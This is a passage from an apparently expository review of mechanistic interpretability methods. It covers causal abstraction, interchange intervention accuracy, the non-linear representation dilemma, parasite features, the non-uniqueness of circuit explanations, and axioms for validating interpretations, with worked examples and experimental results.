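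Geiger and colleagues treat sparse autoencoders and DAS as two ways of finding an alignment map. DAS starts with the variables of a hypothesis, while a sparse autoencoder learns features without one, and a researcher must then match those features to variables. Sparse autoencoders fit the definition of an alignment map less closely, because the map must be exactly reversible and an autoencoder loses part of the activation when it reconstructs it.

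The framework also allows for degrees of faithfulness. Exact abstraction requires the two models to agree under every permitted intervention, so a single failure refutes it. Geiger and colleagues therefore define approximate abstraction, which measures how closely the models agree. IIA is one such measure. By this measure, an algorithm with an IIA of 90% is a fairly faithful description of the network on the tested interventions. However, the average does not show whether the remaining 10% are scattered at random or are, for example, every case in which one of the numbers is negative.

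With a common language, researchers can compare hypotheses and state what each test would have to show. The language alone doesn't make any of the methods reliable, and their reliability depends heavily on which alignment maps are allowed.

### The theorem of Sutter and colleagues

The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved, under five assumptions, that if φ can be any one-to-one function, any network can be mapped to any algorithm that solves the same task, so the definition excludes almost nothing.

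- The set of possible inputs is countable. This holds for text, since every text is a finite string of tokens.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights meets this condition with probability 1, if its numbers have unlimited precision.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output. This can fail when the vocabulary is very large compared with the width of the network, though in practice language models seem able to produce nearly every token.
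- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm a coordinate of its own, in the right order, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs φ layer by layer, and the addition example shows the idea. Because there are countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, we can choose φ so that each coordinate takes a different value for every input. The coordinate assigned to s then identifies the whole input, so a lookup table can translate it into a + b, or just as well into b + c or anything else that depends on the input.

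In the swap, the experimenter takes the coordinate for s from (4, 5, 6) and the others from (1, 2, 3). No ordinary run produces this combination, so the proof can still choose which activations φ⁻¹ returns for it. Both inputs can be recovered from the combination, and so can the algorithm's answer after the swap, which is 12. The proof therefore defines φ⁻¹ to return activations from which the rest of the network outputs 12. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. There are uncountably many of them, enough to use different ones for every combination and keep φ one-to-one.

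The map now performs the whole algorithm, so the network would pass the test even if it had never computed a + b. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is vacuous without an assumption about how networks encode information. They call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss information that the network encodes in another form, but unrestricted maps can find any algorithm.

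The theorem refutes a definition on which a network implements an algorithm if some map makes the two agree. It doesn't show that DAS with a linear map gives wrong answers. Constructing the theorem's map also requires knowing every activation the network can produce, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting. Whether a researcher could learn such a map from data is an empirical question.

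### Alignments with random networks

Sutter and colleagues first experimented with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four short vectors, x₁ to x₄, and the correct answer is "true" if x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ are both true or both false. They trained a small network with three layers of 16 neurons and tested three algorithms. One computes both equalities as inner variables, another computes only x₁ = x₂, and the third copies x₁ and computes the rest in a single step.

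For the two algorithms that compute equalities, IIA fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps but was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps, which were reversible neural networks. The linear result alone would suggest that the network no longer keeps the two equalities in a usable form at that depth. Even on a network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs.

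IIA for the algorithm that copies x₁ stayed at about 50% with every map, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues traced the failure to the map's limited capacity. When they trained it on only 1,000 examples instead of 1.28 million, it fitted those examples with an IIA above 99%. No two of the 1.28 million inputs they checked had the same activations, so the activations probably contained the information about x₁. In practice, then, a flexible map can't be fitted to every algorithm, but the obstacle is the map's size and training, not how well the algorithm describes the network.

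The second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the IOI task. The algorithm under test records in one inner variable whether the second clause begins with the first or second name, then outputs the other name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but Sutter and colleagues aligned the algorithm with all the models. IIA was 100% on randomly initialised models of every size.

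The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so it does not cover these random models. Their perfect scores mean that training φ taught the map to do the task itself. The trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters scored lower than the same models with random weights, perhaps because late in training their activations become so similar in direction that the map cannot easily distinguish inputs.

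Training reduced how complex the map had to be. The model with 410 million parameters began to solve the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers gave nearly perfect IIA from the start of training to the end. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training progressed. Linear maps came close only on the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the analysis on five other training runs of the same model, most gave similar results. In one run the model never learned the task, and in another they found no alignment even with a complex map, which they attribute to poor training of the map.

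### An illusion in subspace patching

In 2023, Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described a separate problem, specific to linear maps. When an experimenter patches only the component of an activation along one direction, as DAS does, the output may change as predicted even though that direction combines two others that are unrelated in the network's normal operation. One is a disconnected direction, which differs between the inputs but has no effect on later computation. The other is a dormant direction, which has the same value on all ordinary inputs but would affect the output if something changed it.

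An activation can be written as a pair (disconnected, dormant), with base (−1, 0) and source (1, 0). Patching the disconnected component gives (1, 0), which has no effect because the output doesn't depend on that component. Patching the dormant component changes nothing either, since both values are 0. Patching along the diagonal (1, 1) replaces the base's projection onto the diagonal with the source's, which adds (1, 1) to the base and gives (0, 1). The dormant component is now active, so the output changes and the diagonal appears to encode the variable.

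Wu, Geiger and others replied that such a direction is not necessarily unfaithful. As *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument, a genuine feature need not be perpendicular to everything that later layers ignore, and if part of it lies in a disconnected direction, patching the feature will also move the activation in that direction. Wu, Geiger and others also argued that the illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a patch, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. Geiger is an author of both the original paper and the reply.

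The reply seems right that a disconnected component is not proof of an error. But a high IIA is compatible with either reading, so the experimenter has to show separately that the network uses the direction when nobody is intervening.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features*, which shares four authors with the theorem paper, generalises the problem. It considers a model that makes verbs agree with the number of the subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Adding a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, with no outgoing connections, doesn't change the model's behaviour. Yet a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls verb number will pass an interchange test for an absurd algorithm, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. The paper calls such a direction a parasite feature. Unlike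 Makelov and colleagues' example, it needs neither a disconnected nor a dormant direction. A trained model may use gender for something else, such as choosing between "he" and "she", and the direction for verb number is active on ordinary inputs.

A second theorem gives conditions under which an invertible linear map can produce this result. Suppose one direction separates two classes of input, with each class at least δ_disc from zero on its own side, so that they are at least 2δ_disc apart. Let ε_spread be the largest difference within a class. Along another direction, the output flips when the activation passes a threshold of ±δ_steer. Activations reach at most ε_max along this direction and stay at least ε_gap away from the thresholds. To flip every output, a swap between classes may have to move the activation by ε_max + δ_steer. The map must therefore magnify differences by a factor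 of (ε_max + δ_steer)/(2δ_disc). A swap within a class, magnified by the same factor, must not cross a threshold. Both are possible if

ε_gap / ε_spread > (ε_max + δ_steer) / (2δ_disc)

and the two directions are not the same. Tight, well-separated clusters satisfy this inequality easily. Nothing in it concerns whether the network ever connects the two directions. A similar theorem, with stricter conditions, covers maps that only rotate the axes.

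The experiments used a map that rotates the activations and then applies a general linear transformation to two coordinates. In Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, this map made the subject's gender control the verb's number on held-out sentences. A pure rotation had a weaker effect and couldn't align the features consistently.

The other main case is more worrying because the hypothesis is sensible. When a language model adds 27 and 64, it might compute a variable that records whether to carry a one. An interpretability benchmark had proposed this variable for Llama 3.1 8B, but rotations had failed to find it. The slightly more flexible map found a direction that controls the tens digit as predicted. *Parasite Features* then examined the two coordinates by placing activations across the plane and recording how the answer changed. One diagonal separated inputs with a carry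 from those without, while moving along the perpendicular diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10. The paper compares this with a feature it takes to be genuine, whether the subject is singular or plural in ordinary subject-verb agreement. There, the two directions could be lined up, and the inputs already lay in the matching output regions.

Removing the plane from Llama's activations lowered its accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12%, give or take 0.13 points. Llama clearly doesn't need the plane for most additions, although the drop is somewhat larger than the results for random planes would suggest. According to the paper, other components may be compensating, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. The paper also defines causally unrelated directions only informally, giving conditions that should be sufficient but no full definition.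 Llama may still compute a carry in some other form, so the experiment undermines one piece of evidence for the variable without showing that the variable is absent.

### Restricting, penalising and testing the map

The simplest response to the dilemma is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to believe that the relevant features are linear. Linear maps block the construction in their proof, and on the IOI task their scores tracked the model's real ability much more closely than those of non-linear maps. But a researcher who assumes linearity can't cite the results as evidence for it, and the evidence on whether features are linear is mixed. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Parasite features show that even an invertible linear map can be flexible enough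 to mislead.

Another option is to penalise complexity and prefer the simplest map that works. But if a linear map reaches 85% and a two-layer map reaches 97%, no principle determines whether the extra 12 points justify the extra layer. Probing researchers had the same argument years earlier, and proposed checking how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, reporting accuracy at each level of complexity, or counting the information needed to describe the probe. Sutter and colleagues say that none of these proposals settled the matter. The results from training still suggest that complexity is informative. Plotting IIA against map complexity for both the trained network and a randomly initialised one would show how much of the score the map can achieve alone. This applies the null-model test for probes to alignment maps, and it avoids having to choose one correct level of complexity.

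The best direct evidence supports testing the map on inputs that differ from its training data. In the main IOI experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on entirely different names, even complex maps could no longer align the random network. On the trained network, non-linear maps still gave perfect IIA, and linear maps gave reasonably high IIA. Apparently, the maps for the random network had learned facts about particular names, while those for the trained network relied on something that held for names in general.

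This is a strong result, though it comes from one task and one size of model. It suggests that a random split into training and test data is far too easy a test. Anything the map might memorise, such as names in the IOI task or numbers in an addition task, should not appear in both sets.

However, testing on new inputs can't catch every spurious map. The parasite in Pythia-1b worked on held-out sentences because the model separates masculine from feminine subjects, and this separation extends to new sentences. The link between gender and the verb is spurious, and the map supplies it each time. Detecting this requires a different check, such as removing the direction to see whether normal performance suffers, or testing whether the coordinate that distinguishes the inputs is also the one that changes the output.

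A high IIA on new inputs, well above that of a random network, is therefore good evidence that a map reflects real structure in the activations. It is weaker evidence that the network uses this structure as the algorithm describes. Other maps may also pass all of these checks, since Méloux and others have aligned several different algorithms with the same small network.

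## Small networks in which every explanation can be listed

Researchers usually test one explanation of a network at a time, so they rarely learn how many others would have passed the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted them by training networks so small that a computer can check the candidate circuits and algorithms one by one. They tested whether exactly one meets the usual criteria, as interpretability papers tend to assume. Wang and colleagues, for instance, wrote of discovering "the circuit" for the IOI task, and Méloux and colleagues found similar wording in five other papers.

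They take the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. They call two explanations incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. The restriction matters because two explanations at different levels of detail can both be true.

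### Circuit first or algorithm first

One way to explain a network is to find a circuit that reproduces its behaviour and then work out what the parts compute. Méloux and colleagues call this "where-then-what". They test a circuit by deleting every neuron and connection outside it and running what is left. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit S and the full network g disagree:

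error(S) = 1 − (1/N) Σ 1[S(x) = g(x)]

where N is the number of inputs and the bracket counts 1 for each agreement. A circuit with zero error is perfect. To interpret it, they assign each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and a threshold that divides its activations into 0s and 1s. The interpretation is consistent if the gate, applied to the translated inputs of the neuron, always gives the same bit as the neuron's own translated activation.

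The other strategy, "what-then-where", starts with an algorithm and looks for the neurons that represent its variables. DAS works this way, and the criterion is IIA. Finding an alignment in a tiny network doesn't require gradient descent, so Méloux and colleagues tried the possible groups of neurons and ways of translating their activations into values of the variables.

### The count for XOR

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

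The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. The algorithm-first search was limited to two algorithms tried by hand. Both reached an IIA of 100%, and together they had 159 different alignments with the network, not counting those contained in larger ones. So the criteria did not determine which circuit matters, what it computes, which algorithm the network runs or where in the network that algorithm runs.

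Méloux and colleagues describe a second XOR network in more detail, which shows where such numbers come from. It has 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations, and they list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. This circuit uses two neurons in the first hidden layer. The listed thresholds imply that each neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are. A threshold between the highest and middle levels makes the neuron a NOR gate (1 only if both inputs are 0). A threshold between the middle and lowest levels makes it a NAND gate (0 only if both inputs are 1). In 12 of the interpretations, the left neuron is NAND and the right one is NOR, and in the other 12 the gates are swapped. The interpretations within each group of 12 differ in the second hidden layer and at the output neuron.

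Part of this ambiguity arises because the search allows only variables with two values, while these neurons have three levels. A variable that counts the 1s in the input would describe either neuron better than NAND or NOR does. Méloux and colleagues chose Boolean gates because they can express any computation and are enough to produce counterexamples. That choice is fair, but we can infer little from the totals about how ambiguous a network would be if explanations could use better-suited variables.

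The algorithm-first results for the same network also need some discounting. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four passed, with 12 alignments between them. Two of the four are

(a NAND b) AND (a OR b)

NOT((a AND b) OR (a NOR b))

Two of the four formulas are the same calculation with the labels 0 and 1 swapped on the inner variables, so the neuron that stands for NAND in one stands for AND in the other. The remaining two are related in the same way and only add a redundant step that combines the finished XOR with OR again. If we treat swapped labels as harmless, two algorithms remain, and they are nearly the same. There is still real uncertainty about where OR is, because either of two neurons could represent it.

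### Larger networks, more tasks, longer training

Méloux and colleagues then trained many networks with k neurons in each of the two hidden layers. As k rose from 2 to 5, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. The medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. The circuit figures are lower bounds, since the search skipped circuits that keep 70% or more of the components. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

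Training a network on several gates at once had the opposite effect. With k fixed at 3, both counts fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and then stopped changing significantly. Méloux and colleagues had expected a decline, because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity for each one. A language model is much larger than these networks but also performs many more tasks, so the two trends would change the counts in opposite directions, and the experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

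Changing how the networks were trained did little to narrow down the possible explanations. Training to a loss of 10⁻⁵ or lower modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of places where each one fitted. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but the interpretations per circuit rose from 2,270 to 16,400, and the total number of interpretations also rose. Skewed training data, in which some inputs were much more common than others, led to more circuits but fewer interpretations of each. Neither noise nor skew significantly changed the algorithm-first counts.

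Some networks with random weights happen to compute a logic gate without training, and Méloux and colleagues found several explanations for these as well. This case differs from the probe that decoded sentiment from an untrained BERT, because a random network that computes OR has a real computation to explain. The finding shows only that training isn't the source of the ambiguity.

Their one larger network, which classifies handwritten digits as 0 or 1, has 784 inputs, two layers of 128 neurons, and then a narrow tail with layers of 3, 3, 3 and 1. Enumerating the circuits in the whole network is infeasible, but they found 3,209 in the tail. Each of these forms a valid circuit for the whole network when joined to the intact front, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits. The argument is sound, but the tail is about as small as the networks in the earlier experiments, so the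 result adds little evidence about wide layers.

### A definition of identifiability

To put these findings into a general form, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines an interpretability task as a triple (μ, 𝓔, D), where μ is a probability distribution over causal questions about the network, 𝓔 is a class of admissible explanations and D is a measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation e in 𝓔, up to symmetries accepted beforehand (such as swapping the labels 0 and 1), minimises L_μ(e), the average error from the first section taken over questions drawn from μ. Even a unique best explanation is of little use if its error is high.

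IIA equals 1 − L_μ(e) if μ gives equal weight to every interchange intervention and D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.

Identifiability therefore depends on the task as well as the network, and changing the questions can completely change a component's apparent role. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, that seemed to matter when it answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the margin between the logits of the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from questions about other capitals also did almost nothing, and the activations barely vary between questions. The model seems to depend on a roughly constant signal from these neurons, and there is no evidence that they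 carry information about a particular capital, such as Paris.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of ambiguity, both of which fit this scheme. Underspecification requires a smaller 𝓔, while overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that each suffice for the behaviour, requires a richer μ. The NAND and NOR readings look like underspecification, since the same activations support both. The dozens of perfect circuits suggest overdetermination.

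If at least one admissible explanation answers every question correctly, narrowing the set of questions never helps single out one explanation, because dropping a question can add explanations to the set of perfect ones but never remove any. Narrowing 𝓔 can produce uniqueness, but the result may be artificial, since a researcher who admits only one candidate will always end up with one explanation. The paper accepts that researchers have to make such choices and recommends reporting them as assumptions.

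### Two pathways that each suffice

The paper's worked example is the "A or B" network from the first section. Its input X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Both components copy X, so the output Y always equals X.

There are four possible circuits: {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty one. Everything outside a circuit is set to 0. Intervening on a component can change the circuit's output only if the component is in the circuit. The error on a question is the probability, over X, that the circuit's output differs from the network's.

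Ordinary ablation faithfulness measures only how well a circuit matches the network's output when nobody intervenes on the network. By that measure, {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfect, as noted in the first section, and the empty circuit has an error of p.

Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no preference that treats them alike, including one for small circuits, can favor {A} over {B} or the reverse. Minimality also rules out {A, B}, the only circuit that describes both pathways.

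We now add four questions about the output when A is forced to 0, A is forced to 1, B is forced to 0, and B is forced to 1. With p = 1/2, the errors are as follows.

| Question | Network's output | {A} | {B} | {A, B} | Empty circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A forced to 0 | X | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B forced to 0 | X | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
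| B forced to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average, equal weights | | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |

When A is forced to 0, B still carries the input to the network's output, so Y = X. The circuit {A} lacks B and outputs 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1. When B is forced to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input, but {A} still outputs X, which is wrong whenever X is 0. These two errors are p and 1 − p, which sum to 1, so the average error is 0.2 for any p. Only {A, B} has zero error, so the task is now identifiable.

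The interventions on A would have been enough. Forcing A to 0 refutes {A}, and forcing A to 1 refutes {B}. The second intervention refutes {B} because A isn't part of {B}, so if {B} were the complete explanation, changing A would make no difference. Ablation tests of a circuit usually fix everything outside the circuit at one value and never check whether changing those parts makes a difference.

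Forcing A to 1 is also an interchange intervention, because 1 is the value A takes when the input is 1. This explains why IIA can separate circuits that ablation cannot, and it fits the much lower counts in the algorithm-first searches. Even so, Méloux and colleagues found many alignments with perfect IIA. IIA scores each hypothesis separately, so two incompatible hypotheses can both get perfect scores.

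### Listing subsets in language models

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can pick a few components and test every subset of them. Yavuz did this for questions that take two steps, such as one about the Lion King whose answer is Scar and whose intermediate step is Simba. For each question he chose 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, whereas patching 12 random neurons never did. He measured the effect of all 4,096 subsets of the 12 chosen neurons.

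Most of the groups contained smaller subsets that were sufficient on their own. In the Lion King case, 4 of the 12 neurons were enough for Qwen3-1.7B, 8 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 for Gemma-3-1B. Yavuz then looked for pairs of smallest sufficient subsets with no neuron in common. Such pairs existed for 3 of the 10 questions where the full group changed Qwen's preferred answer, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. They were more common where the model's initial confidence was low, although he chose the cut-off for low confidence after seeing some of the results. Patching in activations from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably, so some of these subsets may disrupt the model's reasoning without carrying "Simba".

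He, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained a more encouraging result in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer in the IOI task, meaning that swapping in those heads' activations from another prompt nearly always swaps the answer. This set is narrower than the 26-head circuit, which is supposed to include every step. GPT-2 small needs three heads. In five models with the same architecture that differ only in their random seed, two heads are enough, and each model has exactly one such pair among its 144 heads. Looking for the smallest set therefore does select a single answer in these five models, because no symmetry makes two pairs interchangeable. What the two heads compute is still unknown.

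The same work shows that networks that perform equally well can have circuits of different sizes. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time, to track whether the sequence so far contains an odd number of 1s. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. At a success threshold of 90%, the smallest set of units that carries the running answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

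### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm and that interpretability should recover it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a position of this kind in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that the learned internal structure of a network that generalises contains a unique explanation of the network's behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation. An explanation is faithful in a weak sense if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is faithful in their stronger sense only if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer.

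This standard works well for the two pathways. The circuit {A} fails it because it sets B to 0 when the network has B at 1, even though the circuit's output is right. The standard is less useful for the neuron that could be NAND or NOR, because both readings come from the same activations and differ only in where the threshold is placed. A realist can reply that neither reading is the true explanation and that the neuron is counting. The difficulty is then choosing the right vocabulary, and the criterion of matching activations gives no way to make that choice.

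Pragmatists ask only that an explanation help people predict or control the network. Méloux and colleagues give an example from physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is convenient. If all the surviving explanations of a network also made the same predictions, having more than one would be harmless.

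But {A} and {B} make different predictions. Suppose a developer wants to remove the behaviour and has {A} as its explanation. Deleting A changes nothing, because B takes over, so the explanation doesn't help the developer even though it passed its test. Pragmatists therefore need uniqueness as well, at least among explanations that make different predictions about something they intend to do. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that this is a practical concern, because the circuits it obtained were not functionally interchangeable. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, add that success on a practical measure doesn't explain when that success will carry over to new conditions, and that explaining this requires causal assumptions.

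A third option is to report all the explanations that fit equally well. When the two pathways have been tested only by ablation, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends saying that either pathway suffices and that both are consistent with the data. Saying so is honest and would have warned the developer. For the XOR network, however, the report would have to list 45,543 interpretations, which is too many for anyone to read.

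Such a list is more useful when one looks for what the explanations share. All 24 interpretations of the circuit described earlier assign NAND to one of the two first-layer neurons and NOR to the other. They differ on which neuron computes which, but anyone who accepts the Boolean vocabulary can conclude that the first layer computes both. Joshi and colleagues define identifiability to cover such cases. Under their definition, evidence may determine a class of indistinguishable hypotheses, and any quantity that is the same throughout the class, without determining which hypothesis is true.

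A weaker claim can therefore be secure when a stronger one isn't. If another three heads would do, "these three heads are the circuit" is false, but "some set of at most three heads carries the answer" is still true. He and colleagues prove that finitely many interventions can establish a claim, at any chosen error rate, exactly when the available interventions can distinguish the network from every network for which the claim is false, by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero. They applied the method to seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters and certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits and about a mechanism for refusing requests. A claim about the size of the smallest sufficient set gives much less information than an algorithm would, and the developer couldn't use it to decide what to delete, but a rival explanation with different heads can't overturn it.

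## Axioms for a valid interpretation, and a test of whether two models share one

Analysts who explain a network usually decide for themselves what evidence is enough. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) replace part of that judgement with four axioms, which are conditions that anyone can check on test data. They borrow the idea from abstract interpretation, a branch of program analysis that approximates what a program does to make it easier to analyse. They leave the analyst to judge whether a person can understand the interpretation.

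### The four axioms

The analyst first divides the network into steps, such as its layers. The interpretation must be a program with the same number of steps that operates on discrete symbols instead of activations. For each step i, a function αᵢ maps the activations after that step to symbols, much as a probe does, and a function γᵢ maps symbols to activations that stand for them.

Let Fᵢ(x) be the network's activations after its first i steps on input x, and Hᵢ(x) the interpretation's symbols after its first i steps. Let hᵢ be step i of the interpretation alone, Rᵢ the rest of the network after step i, and F(x) the network's final output. An interpretation is valid with error ε if each of the following holds at every step.

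- Prefix equivalence: after i steps, the interpretation has the symbols that αᵢ reads from the network. Pr[αᵢ(Fᵢ(x)) = Hᵢ(x)] ≥ 1 − ε
- Component equivalence: step i of the interpretation gives the right symbols when it starts from the network's own activations. Pr[αᵢ(Fᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Fᵢ₋₁(x)))] ≥ 1 − ε
- Prefix replaceability: the interpretation can take over the first i steps without changing the network's output. Pr[Rᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ(x))) = F(x)] ≥ 1 − ε
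- Component replaceability: the interpretation can take over step i alone without changing the output. Pr[Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Fᵢ₋₁(x))))) = F(x)] ≥ 1 − ε

The probabilities are over inputs drawn from a chosen distribution, so estimating ε only requires counting failures on a test set. Palumbo and colleagues report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

The equivalence axioms compare intermediate values directly, whereas IIA compares only outputs. This matters when a network stores 1/x but is interpreted as storing x. Interchange interventions can't distinguish these cases, because inputs with the same x also have the same 1/x. Prefix equivalence can, but only if α must be linear. If α is unrestricted, the wrong interpretation passes, which is an example of the non-linear representation dilemma.

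### How errors combine

Suppose a network takes a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, adds 1 and then doubles the result. An analyst describes both steps correctly, except that the first description turns 1 into 3 and the second turns 11 into 20. Each of the analyst's steps alone is wrong for one input in ten, but together they are wrong for two, because they turn 1 into 6 instead of 4 and 10 into 20 instead of 22.

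Palumbo and colleagues prove that if every component errs on at most ε of inputs, the first i steps together err on at most iε. With 24 steps and 1% error each, the bound is 24%, and if the errors are independent, the total error is still about 21%. At 100 steps the bound is 100%, which is uninformative. Replaceability has no such bound unless every step of the network is reversible and γ exactly undoes α. An analyst therefore can't assume the whole interpretation is sound just because each component passes its own check.

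Checking only the whole is no better. Suppose another analyst claims that the network adds 2, then doubles and subtracts 2. The final answer is always right, because 2(x + 2) − 2 = 2(x + 1), but both steps are wrong on every input. Prefix equivalence catches this after the first step, and component equivalence catches it at each step. (If all prefixes have been checked for equivalence, including the short ones, the component check adds less. A component can fail only where the prefix before it or the prefix ending with it fails, so its error is at most 2ε. It is still useful for finding out which step is at fault.)

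### A network that solves logic puzzles

Palumbo and colleagues' main case study is a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)", and the task is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network reached 99.76% accuracy.

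In the first layer, the token for the second variable in each clause attends mainly to itself and to the first variable. Palumbo and colleagues inferred that this layer parses the formula into clauses. The second layer's attention patterns were much less helpful, so they examined its MLP. Only 34 of the MLP's 512 neurons noticeably affect the decision, and all 34 push towards "satisfiable". Each responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, and the network apparently checks the formula against all of them, then answers "satisfiable" if any of the 34 neurons is active enough.

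They described the neurons in two ways. The simpler description gives each neuron a list of assignments and predicts that the neuron will be active if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses small decision trees, in which a satisfying assignment can also make a neuron less active. The errors were as follows.

| Step of the interpretation | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |
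|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse the clauses | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Try assignments (trees) | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Try assignments (lists) | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Combine the results (after trees) | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Combine the results (after lists) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The parser made no mistakes on the test set if "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" count as the same clause, but its error is 85% if the order matters. Even when order is ignored, replacing the first layer with the parser changes 4.2% of the network's outputs. The replacement uses one standard activation for each clause, and the real activations evidently carry additional information that the second layer sometimes uses. Replacing both of the first two steps changes fewer outputs than replacing the first alone, so errors can also shrink from one step to the next.

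The results for the neurons are the best argument for the axioms. The lists match the model's outputs better than the trees do, with an error of 0.3% against 1.3%, but they are clearly worse at describing what the neurons do. An analyst who looked only at outputs would have picked the less accurate description of the mechanism. Even the trees get at least one of the 34 neurons wrong on up to 18.2% of formulas, and this is the error of the whole interpretation, because the axiom with the largest error determines the overall error.

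Some of the good results also depend on how the analyst translates between activations and the interpretation. α counts a neuron as active above 0.5, but γ sets an active neuron to 2 when writing to the network. Without this amplification, the replaceability error rises from 1.3% to 24.9% for the trees and from 0.3% to 13.5% for the lists. A plain "or" leaves out that real neurons often reach only moderate activations and that several of them contribute to one decision.

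### Modular addition, and the choice of what counts as equal

The second case study tests an existing interpretation. Nanda and others had trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, meaning that the sum starts again from 0 when it reaches 113. They concluded that the network represents a and b as sines and cosines at five frequencies, combines them into sines and cosines of a + b, and then computes

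Σₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

for every possible answer c, where the wₖ are the frequencies. Every cosine in the sum reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, so the network picks the c with the largest total. Their evidence resembled the two component axioms, and they had not checked prefixes.

Palumbo and colleagues checked all four axioms and found an error of 0.03%, which corresponds to no failures on the test data. But the equivalence axioms need values that can match exactly, and sines and cosines are continuous, so the team counted two values of the middle step as equal if they had identical effects on everything downstream. When the team instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the error was 100%. The interpretation predicts how the middle step affects the answer, but not the numbers it produces. Defining equality by downstream effects largely turns the equivalence axioms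 for that step into another test of outputs, without the advantage they had in the 2-SAT network, a trade-off that Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge.

### Interpretations that pass and still disagree

The axioms let other people check an interpretation. Anyone with the network, the program, the translation functions and the test data can recompute ε and dispute a particular step. Palumbo and colleagues consider the axioms necessary but possibly not sufficient.

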